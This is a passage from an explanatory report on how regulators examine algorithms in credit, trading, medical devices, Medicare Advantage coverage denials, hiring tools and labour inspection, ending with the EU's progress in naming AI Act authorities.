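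The published evidence therefore supports the narrow conclusion that the bank did not treat women worse than men with similar finances. The inquiry took 16 months, but within days of the first tweets the bank had dropped one of the most frustrating rules, a six-month wait before customers could ask for a higher limit. The department also criticised the bank's explanations, although the law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit.

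### The fight over traders' source code

The New York department never needed to read the bank's code. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, spent several years seeking easier access to trading firms' code after two events alarmed it. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares and share-index futures plunged and recovered extremely quickly. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

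In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required firms to keep their source code in repositories. One commissioner, J. Christopher Giancarlo, described the repositories in a statement on the CFTC's website as open to the CFTC and the Justice Department at any time and for any reason. Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) explains that the agency could already obtain code with a subpoena, which the owner can challenge. The proposal would have removed that protection and made code available for routine surveillance.

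After strong opposition, the CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 by a vote of two to one. A majority of the commissioners would have to approve each staff demand for code. A minimum trading volume would limit the rules to about 120 firms, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016).

Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, gave the main objections:

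- **Due process.** A subpoena lets owners dispute what they must hand over, when and how. The new procedure gave them no say.
- **Security.** Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and a former OCC employee had lost two drives holding thousands of files. He suggested that the CFTC read code on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and return it afterwards.
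- **Precedent.** Other regulators and foreign governments, including China's, might demand the same.
- **Bought software.** Many firms use trading programs from other companies, which had already refused to share their code.

He also pointed out that the new procedure would be no faster than a subpoena, since both needed a vote of the commissioners. That was a strong argument against the revised version, which no longer gave staff quick access but still took away the owners' right to object. His security concerns were easier to meet, because his own suggestions would have dealt with much of the problem.

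The code may also not have revealed much. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, traced the Flash Crash to a large automated sale and other firms' programs reacting to it. The exchanges' order records showed this, but no single firm's code would have. In Knight's case, the SEC found that a technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, where an old program then ran out of control. An inspector who read the new code would probably have missed the problem.

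The proposal stalled after Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and in June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects any duty to hand over source code without a subpoena, the registration of extra traders, and the proposal's detailed list of risk controls. Heath Tarbert, then chairman, argued that the list would have frozen the controls of 2015 in place. The CFTC instead proposed three short principles that left exchanges to design their own controls. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, accepted that parts of the proposal may have been "a bridge too far" but thought the rest worth keeping. The other dissenter, Rostin Behnam, noted that message traffic in one futures market had reportedly risen tenfold in the autumn of 2019, which limits on messages might have prevented.

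### Lenders' and insurers' AI since 2025

European supervisors have so far mostly explained what they will ask for. In August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, set out how existing insurance law applies to AI, including records, data quality and human oversight. The AI Act's high-risk duties will cover credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but only from December 2027. In the United States, where states regulate insurance, a group of state regulators began in 2026 to test a common set of questions about insurers' AI.

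American bank regulators are moving away from disparate impact, which was part of the test New York applied to the Apple Card. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its fair-lending rules. The OCC still has examiners and can demand the data, but an examiner who found that a neutral-looking model turned down far more women than men would no longer treat the difference as a possible violation. In a report, the New York City Comptroller describes the consumer bureau as gutted and urges the city and state to fill the gaps.

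Some states already take action against lenders over their algorithms. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its automated lending decisions. One of its models had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects.

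### How quickly other inspectorates could copy this

Parliament could pass a single law giving another inspectorate the power to approve models. The EU chose not to do this for hiring tools, which developers mostly assess themselves. But the ECB's findings show that approval does little good if the examination behind it is weak.

A standing relationship between a regulator and the firms it inspects takes longer to build. When the complaints about the Apple Card appeared, the New York department already supervised the bank and had a unit that tested lenders for discrimination. The CFTC wanted very deep access to firms, many of which had never registered with it. Those unregistered firms had no licence from the agency to lose, and their code was their most valuable secret.

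The ECB prepared its guide and tests in little more than a year. That was possible only because national authorities had been approving banks' models since the 2000s and could lend it specialists. Even so, the ECB had trouble finding enough specialists. A labour inspectorate that started today could copy the standard data requests and the cross-checking of reports fairly quickly, but it would have few specialists to borrow.

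Collecting records took the banks longest, because few loans default and a model needs data from bad years as well as good ones. Delivery platforms would need less time. Glovo's riders in Italy make far more deliveries in a month than most banks record defaults in a decade, and the app logs each one. If the law required platforms to keep those logs, along with every offer, refusal and login, inspectors could have a usable sample within weeks. Without such a requirement, a company can delete them, as Foodinho did with its riders' shift records.

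## Device reviews and claims audits: health regulators

Bank supervisors can compare a credit model's predictions with later defaults. Health regulators rarely have records that good, because hospitals do not log every tumour that software misses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. The agency that runs Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, audits insurers' decisions about individual patients. England's care inspectorate visits clinics, including some that use software to advise patients.

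### How the FDA reviews an AI device

Suppose a developer wants to sell software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical studies, and new types of lower-risk device go through a procedure called De Novo. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, under which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The stroke detector can therefore get clearance by performing about as well as an older detector, without evidence that patients recover better.

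The FDA's reviewers mostly read what the developer sends them: a description of the model, an account of the data and the results of tests on cases the developer chose. They can ask questions and demand more testing, but they do not normally run the model or read its code. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, an FDA draft from January 2025, recommends what a submission should contain and includes an example of a "model card", a short standard summary of what a model does and how well it performs.

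After clearing a device, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 of these summaries and found large gaps:

| Missing from the summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 368 | 53.3% |
| Number of test sites | 564 | 81.6% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients | 660 | 95.5% |

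The FDA may have seen more than it published, so these gaps do not prove that reviewers cleared devices without test data. But because of the gaps, a hospital cannot check whether the developer tested the software on patients like its own.

Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 30 of those 300 have the disease and the software finds 27 of them, it has detected 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. If a fifth of the patients belong to ethnic minorities, only about six of those minority patients have the disease, which is too few to show whether the software works as well for them as for other patients. Developers can reduce this problem by including extra patients who have the disease.

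Trials that follow patients are rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the devices. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices but only three of those 34. Accuracy may be enough to judge software that measures a bone on an X-ray, but a trial matters more for a stroke detector, whose purpose is faster treatment.

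### Changes to a cleared model

Developers retrain their models, and a new submission for every update would be slow. Since a 2022 change in the law, a developer can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. A plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks and benefits. According to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the final guidance also covers what the developer must tell users and when a change still needs a new submission.

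For example, the developer of the stroke detector might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one in 1,000 scans that the developer kept out of training. If it passes, the developer can release it without going back to the FDA. Software that looks for a different disease would need a new submission.

This arrangement is better than the Garante's order that Foodinho test its own algorithms, because the FDA approves the test before the developer runs it. But the developer still judges its own results, and the FDA may see them only if it later inspects the company's records.

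Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of malfunctions and injuries, which it collects in a database called MAUDE. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* draws on this database. Such reports work reasonably well for a pump that stops, but a stroke that software misses may never be reported, because a doctor who finds it later may not know that software had examined the scan. Measuring how often the software misses strokes would require comparing its output with the final diagnoses of many patients, preferably at several hospitals.

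### The FDA's staff and unfinished rules

The FDA has had specialist AI reviewers for years, which puts it well ahead of most labour inspectorates. But in February 2025 the government dismissed probationary staff at the agency, including people who worked on AI devices, and within days asked some of them to return. In March the health department announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA and promised to spare reviewers and inspectors.

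The January 2025 draft guidance on AI submissions is also unfinished. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, for topics it will complete only as resources permit. In January 2026 the agency revised its policy on software that advises clinicians, and now leaves more of that software outside device review.

### Medicare's rule on algorithms

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare now get their cover from private insurers, through a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, pays an insurer a fixed amount for each member. The insurer can require doctors to get its approval before treatment (prior authorisation), and it saves money when it refuses.

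Insurers can save a lot when a patient who leaves hospital still needing care gets home visits instead of a nursing facility stay. In 2022 traditional Medicare spent about $14,650 on an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and about $1,907 on 30 days of home visits, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that 95% of Medicare Advantage members in 2026 are in plans that require prior authorisation for nursing facility stays.

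Since 1 January 2024, a CMS rule has limited when Medicare Advantage insurers may refuse care. An insurer may refuse care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. It may use its own criteria, which it must publish, only where Medicare's are incomplete. A health professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal made on medical grounds.

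The rule does not ban algorithms. A February 2024 CMS memo lets insurers use them in making coverage decisions, according to Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI in making coverage* (2024). But an algorithm that decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes breaks the rule, according to AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*. Software may therefore predict that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing facility, but the insurer may not stop paying on day 17 because of the prediction alone. The Senate subcommittee complained that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep such a prediction from swaying the person who decides.

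### What Medicare's auditors check

CMS auditors ask an insurer for lists of the requests it has handled, choose samples, and go through the files with its staff. CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, released in July 2025 (WilmerHale, *2024 CMS Audit and Enforcement Report*, 2025), covers the first audits under the new rule. CMS carried out 39 audits of 36 companies, which together insured 87.6% of Medicare Advantage members.

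The auditors checked whether insurers followed Medicare's criteria, published their own, used suitable clinicians for refusals and had set up a committee to oversee the process. None of these checks covered the algorithms themselves. CMS found that insurers generally complied, but warned against drawing conclusions from the first year.

The audits found that some reviewers had overlooked clinical information showing that they should have approved a service, and that an error in one system's logic had caused unintended refusals. A sample of files can reveal both problems, but it is less useful for finding out why a reviewer overlooked something. The reason could be carelessness, a heavy workload or trust in a computer's recommendation.

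A legal dispute over a contract reduced the number of audits in 2025. CMS used the time to simplify its methods, according to its *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, released on 27 July 2026. Auditors now read some case files before talking to the insurer, and they confirmed 75% of corrections without a full repeat audit. The average time to close an audit fell from 219 to 150 days. Skipping the full repeat audit is sensible for a corrected letter template, which an auditor can read, but it would be risky for a change in how reviewers weigh medical evidence. CMS says it keeps its fuller checks for more complex problems.

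The audits again found coverage decisions that did not consider all the available information about the patient. CMS advised insurers not to let staff deny necessary care based on abbreviated summaries of medical records. This advice applies equally to summaries written by AI.

CMS imposed 14 fines totalling $1.54 million for 18 violations, but none was for refusing a nursing facility stay. Seventeen of the violations involved overcharging, payment errors or failures to apply financial protections, and the other involved rejected prescriptions. UnitedHealth, whose insurance arm is the largest in Medicare Advantage, paid $48,869, about the cost of three average nursing facility stays.

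### The denial figures CMS did not have

The Senate subcommittee took a different approach. It obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, and asked them for denial rates by type of care. UnitedHealthcare's figures show why that breakdown matters:

| Share of requests that UnitedHealthcare refused | 2019 | 2022 |
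|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

CMS collected only the overall rate, which hardly changed. If post-acute care made up 2% of all requests, a rise of 14 percentage points in its denial rate would add only 0.28 points to the overall rate, roughly the change in the first row. An agency that checked only the overall rate every year could therefore miss a ninefold increase in denials of nursing care.

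The subcommittee linked the increase to automation. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare was testing software to speed up its reviews, and it moved its post-acute work to naviHealth, a sister company whose nH Predict algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care. According to the minutes of one meeting, a trial of another model had raised the refusal rate because reviewers found evidence against approval that earlier reviews had missed.

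If that explanation is right, some of the extra refusals were correct. The timing does not isolate the effect of nH Predict either, since UnitedHealth says it began using the tool in July 2019, well before the steepest rise. All three insurers told the subcommittee that software could only approve requests and that people made every refusal. Even if that is true, the software could still have influenced those refusals. At CVS, for example, reviewers could see its recommendations.

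The subcommittee's documents also contain evidence of motive that would not appear in any patient's file. A 2019 CVS presentation reported that the company had saved more than $660 million the previous year by refusing inpatient requests. CVS later tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits because it approved too many cases that the company wanted to refuse.

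### What appeals add

The health department's independent inspector general examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that the insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth handled half of all requests. It refused 14% of its share, and insurers reversed 97% of those refusals that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

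Of every 1,000 refusals, about 180 went to appeal and 171 were reversed. This 95% reversal rate cannot be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Nobody reviewed the 820 refusals that were not appealed, so the share of mistaken refusals could be anywhere from about 17% to 99%. Even the 17% includes some refusals that were reasonable until the doctor sent more information.

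A random sample gives a better estimate. The inspector general reported in 2022 that, in a sample of requests refused in 2019 for all kinds of care, 13% met Medicare's rules. To make the same estimate for one algorithm or contractor, CMS would need to know which requests that algorithm or contractor had handled.

The HHS inspector general's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which remained open in August 2026. The agency has also limited a new annual data collection to insurers' internal criteria and dropped a planned audit protocol over concerns about duplicate audits, according to AHA's *CMS finalizes Medicare Part C Utilization Management Annual Data Submission requirements*.

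### nH Predict in court

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict in November 2023. Federal law blocked several of their claims, but the judge let them argue that the company had broken its contracts. UnitedHealth's policy documents said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict tool works, what it was meant to achieve and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth must also name the tool's developers and produce its internal AI board's reviews of the tool. It does not have to produce the source code, or the data, rules and medical guidelines on which the tool is based, because the judge was not persuaded that these were relevant to whether a contract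 was broken. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has yet to rule on that.

That division makes sense because the code could show how the tool arrives at 17 days, but the dispute is about what employees did with the number. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For one patient in the Senate's evidence, nH Predict projected 16.6 days, and 1% of that is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for individual judgement, and if it applied to the average, staff could keep one patient longer only by shortening other stays.

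According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended cover on day 17. One match between a predicted and an actual end date proves little, since the prediction may have been accurate. A court or regulator could learn much more by comparing the two dates across several thousand stays. Recovery times vary, so if cover kept ending within a day of the prediction, even where the notes recorded complications, that would be strong evidence that staff were following the tool.

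The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat their case as a class action. The court expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after it began (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### One file or thousands

Whether a single file is enough depends on what the rule forbids:

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
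|---|---|
| Did a qualified clinician review this refusal? | The patient's file |
| Did this patient meet Medicare's criteria? | The patient's file, read by a doctor |
| Does the insurer refuse one kind of care unusually often? | Denial rates by service, insurer and contractor |
| Do reviewers follow the algorithm instead of the notes? | Predictions, decisions and notes for many patients |

Suppose 13% of an insurer's refusals are wrong and auditors read 30 of them at random. They have a 98% chance of finding at least one wrongful refusal, which is enough to order the insurer to correct it. But to tell that insurer apart from one that is wrong twice as often, they would need to read about 140 refusals from each. A small sample can therefore prove a violation but provide little evidence of whether a new algorithm has raised the error rate.

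CMS can use denial rates to decide where to look, but an insurer with sicker or healthier members may have a good reason for an unusual rate, so someone still has to read the files.

### Babylon: one service, two regulators

In Britain, two bodies oversaw different services run by the company Babylon. Babylon offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested possible causes and next steps. From 2017 it also ran GP at Hand, a general practice within the National Health Service (NHS) that saw many of its patients by video. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care providers in England, oversaw the clinic. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, oversaw the chatbot.

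The CQC inspected Babylon's online doctors in July 2017 and raised concerns about prescribing. Babylon went to the High Court to block the report's publication, then dropped the case and paid £11,000 towards the regulator's costs. The CQC later rated GP at Hand "good". CQC inspectors could examine staff, records and the handling of complaints, but the clinic's rating did not assess the chatbot's medical advice.

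The MHRA had power over Babylon's chatbot, but no one outside the company had to check it before release, because Babylon had registered it as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance. In 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for British general practitioners, above the average pass mark of 72%. Three researchers replied in *The Lancet* that the company's evidence did not show that the system would outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and said it might do much worse.

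David Watkins, a cancer specialist who at first posted anonymously on Twitter, had been testing the chatbot and complaining to both regulators since 2017. In one pair of tests, he described the same chest pain, once as a man and once as a woman of the same age. The chatbot suggested a possible heart problem to the man, but a panic attack or depression to the woman.

Watkins could prove the fault with a few black-box queries and no sample of patients. If the software always gives the same answer to the same symptoms, everyone who enters those symptoms will get the same dangerous answer.

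When Watkins made his identity public in February 2020, Babylon called him a troll. It said that he had run about 2,400 tests and reported fewer than 100 concerns, of which its doctors had confirmed 20 as genuine errors. Those 20 errors, 0.8% of his tests, do not give the chatbot's error rate, because Watkins chose the cases himself and many were meant to expose dangerous mistakes. To find the real rate, a regulator could have compared the chatbot's advice with the diagnoses that doctors later made for the same patients. GP at Hand, which the CQC inspected, would have held some of those diagnoses, while the MHRA regulated the chatbot. Neither regulator published such a comparison.

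In December 2020 the MHRA wrote to Watkins that his concerns were valid and that it shared them. Reaching that point had taken more than three years, during which Babylon corrected individual errors but kept the chatbot available.

In 2021 the MHRA began a programme to reform the rules for medical software, including plans to move much of it into higher risk classes that require an outside check. The MHRA and the CQC also joined a shared advice service for developers. Babylon collapsed in 2023, before the main reforms, and another company bought its British business. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The government left the move to higher risk classes for later legislation, so when those duties began, the maker of a Class I symptom checker could still put it on the market based on its own declaration.

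## Outside reviews and surveys of the inspectorates themselves

Outsiders rarely redo an inspectorate's work to see what it missed. The New York State Comptroller, the state's elected chief auditor, did so in a December 2025 audit of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP enforces Local Law 144, the city's 2021 law on hiring software, and the auditors called its enforcement system "ineffective".

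### What Local Law 144 requires

The law, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool and which characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different process, but *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it.

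The auditor's main result is the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. A ratio below 0.80 is suspect under that rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied with Local Law 144, though it may well have broken other discrimination laws.

The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a conclusion that people reached by other means. If two employers buy the same software for ranking CVs, and one follows the ranking while the other gives it the same weight as an interview, only the first has to publish an audit. Nobody outside the two companies can see how each one uses the ranking.

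Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.60 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 Cornell University students in the autumn of 2023 to look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked a random sample of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

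The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have had no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

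The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fell below 0.8. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The public reports therefore probably make the tools on the market look better than they are.

The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason. If a tool screens 10,000 people, 150 of them Native American, the auditor may leave out that group even if the tool passed 30% of everyone else and none of those 150, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. A minimum number of people would have been a better rule than a minimum percentage.

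By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected only 44 public reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% used software in hiring. Much of that software may only store and sort applications, so the gap may overstate the number of missing audits.

### The Comptroller's second look

The Comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. According to the consultants Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line. They also reviewed the department's own check of 32 companies.

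The department relied mainly on complaints to decide where to look. But three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached it, according to DLA Piper. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. The department had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. A working phone line would probably not have brought in many more complaints, because applicants who get no notice seldom know that software has scored them.

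The check of the 32 companies comes closest to a controlled comparison. The department found one problem in the audits these companies had posted. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

The Comptroller's figure counts potential violations, on which nobody has ruled, and one company may account for several. Even if half of them turned out to be harmless, the department would have missed most of the rest. The 32 companies came from Cornell's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers that had posted audits, so neither review examined an employer that had posted nothing. The worst offenders are probably in that group.

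The auditors blamed the department's procedures. Its staff had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. They also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about the statistics, though they could have.

*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The department's reply supports the Comptroller's reading of the law, since it attributed its reliance on complaints to a lack of resources.

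The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had listed, though it said it might look at some. Its statement that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance is a weak defence, because it had been relying on a complaints line that mostly did not work and on a review that found one problem where others found 17.

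### The same department a year later

In 2026, after the audit, DCWP got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It also set up a Research and Analytics Division for investigations that depend on data.

In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle an investigation by the department. More than $115 million goes to over 260,000 workers, an average of about $440 each, and the rest covers penalties and costs. Law360's *DoorDash To Pay $131.5M To Settle NYC Delivery Pay Probe* reports that the company had underpaid workers, paid some of them late, and left certain trip and waiting time out of its minimum-pay calculations. Prosecutors in Milan accuse Glovo of very similar practices.

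The new division played a leading role in the case, according to Newsroom America's *NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026). It is also developing software that will let workers send their trip and earnings data straight to the department, which would give inspectors a source that the company does not control. The division was still hiring data scientists when the city announced the settlement.

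So the department could analyse a platform's records once it had people assigned to do it, but that does not mean it now enforces Local Law 144 well. A minimum-pay rule sets an amount that a company owes, and DoorDash could hardly claim that it employed no delivery workers. But under the hiring law, an employer can decide that its software is out of scope, and the department has to find that employer before it can disagree.

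### Too few people, too little skill or other priorities

The department blamed a shortage of resources, but one person spending a full day on each company could have reread the audits of all 32 in less than seven weeks. Checking whether an auditor was independent, or whether a company had posted its results properly, takes careful reading and no statistics. The city had specialists for the harder questions, but the department did not ask them. So most of the problems the Comptroller found seem to come from the department's priorities, which more staff alone would not have fixed.

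Lacking skill is a different problem from lacking staff or will. Spanish labour inspectors had enough of both to bring very large cases against Glovo, but an official admitted that nobody had trained them to assess an algorithm. The US road safety regulator lacked software engineers when it first investigated Toyota, and in 2025 it lost staff who understood driver assistance.

Italy is not short of inspectors by the ILO's rough benchmark for rich countries, which is one per 10,000 workers. At the end of 2025 it had 4,366 inspectors, or about one for every 5,500 people in work. Of these, 2,969 were civilians at the national labour inspectorate, 730 worked at the social security institute INPS, 175 worked at the accident insurer INAIL, and 492 were Carabinieri.

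They are busy, however. They made 157,381 inspections in 2025, or about 36 per inspector (Ispettorato nazionale del lavoro, 2026). In a year of 220 working days, that leaves about six days for each inspection, including interviews and paperwork. If an investigation of a delivery platform took five inspectors 60 working days each, they could have made about 49 ordinary inspections in the same time.

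Ordinary inspections also usually find irregularities, which were present in 74% of the cases that the inspectors closed in 2025. Inspectors pick companies they suspect, so this does not mean that three-quarters of Italian firms break the law. An office that gave up 49 inspections would lose about 36 findings. The 2021 reports on the delivery platforms covered more than 60,000 riders but only four companies, so they would add little to a yearly count of inspections. An office that managers judge by such totals has good reason to avoid auditing algorithms, although we cannot tell from these figures whether any Italian office has reasoned this way.

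Ispettorato nazionale del lavoro's *Monitoraggio attività di vigilanza* (2025) recorded 158,069 inspections for 2024, and the 2025 total was almost the same. Social security inspections in that total fell by 14%, from 9,701 to 8,311. Social security inspectors deal with unpaid contributions, the weak part of the Deliveroo case.

The headline figures are a poor guide to skill. The national inspectorate classes 949 of its civilian staff as technical inspectors, but in Italy these are specialists in workplace safety, not software. The inspection totals are divided into labour, social security and accident insurance, so a reader cannot tell how many inspections involved an algorithm.

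In June 2025, Italy's Court of Auditors, which examines public spending, reviewed the national labour inspectorate's work on preventing accidents at work (Corte dei conti, *L’attività di vigilanza infortunistica dell’Ispettorato nazionale del lavoro*, 2025). Ariano (2025), who coordinates the CGIL union's members at the inspectorate, quotes the court as hoping that parliament would take up proposals to change the law and remove constraints on the inspectorate's work. The union has an interest in a bigger inspectorate, and used the quotation to press the labour minister for action.

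Parliament soon had a proposal before it. A Senate dossier from November 2025 covers a measure with an article to strengthen both the inspectorate and the Carabinieri's labour unit (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). The articles around it deal with accident insurance rates, farm work, subcontracting and identity badges for building sites. The new posts may well save lives, but an inspectorate can grow considerably in this way without gaining anyone who can read a database.

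### Naming authorities under the AI Act

EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. A week before that date, not all of them had formally done so, according to Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that runs a reference site on the Act, has kept count since then. Besides a market surveillance authority, each country needs a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify some AI systems. This was the position on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline:

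| Status | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities named | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or a law or announcement pending | 12 | Czechia, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

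The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that misses the deadline.

The count measures whether a government has passed a law or decree, which is only loosely related to whether its inspectors are ready. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act was final, but it is in the middle row because its draft law on the notifying authority was still pending. Ireland is in the top row after designating 15 existing bodies, and so is Cyprus, where a single commissioner does both jobs. The table doesn't show how many people in any of these bodies could test a model.

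Lateness is not a sure sign of a weak administration either. Estonia had named no AI authority by June 2026, but it was one of only four countries to meet the December deadline for the Platform Work Directive. Its government may have dealt with the platform rules first.

All 27 states had named their fundamental rights bodies. Hungary listed one, while Belgium, Germany and Spain each had 20 on the Commission's list. These bodies already existed, so naming them took governments little effort. It is less clear whether an equality body with a dozen lawyers could make sense of the documents it is now entitled to see.

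### What regulators say about their own readiness

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and expects existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors. The government's Office for AI commissioned a study from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, whose researchers asked regulators whether they could do this. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie et al., 2022) examined how regulators could meet the challenge and whether they saw a need for shared capacity, meaning ways to coordinate, exchange knowledge and pool resources. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the result as most regulators being "badly unprepared". The researchers also set out to build a survey tool for tracking readiness over time.

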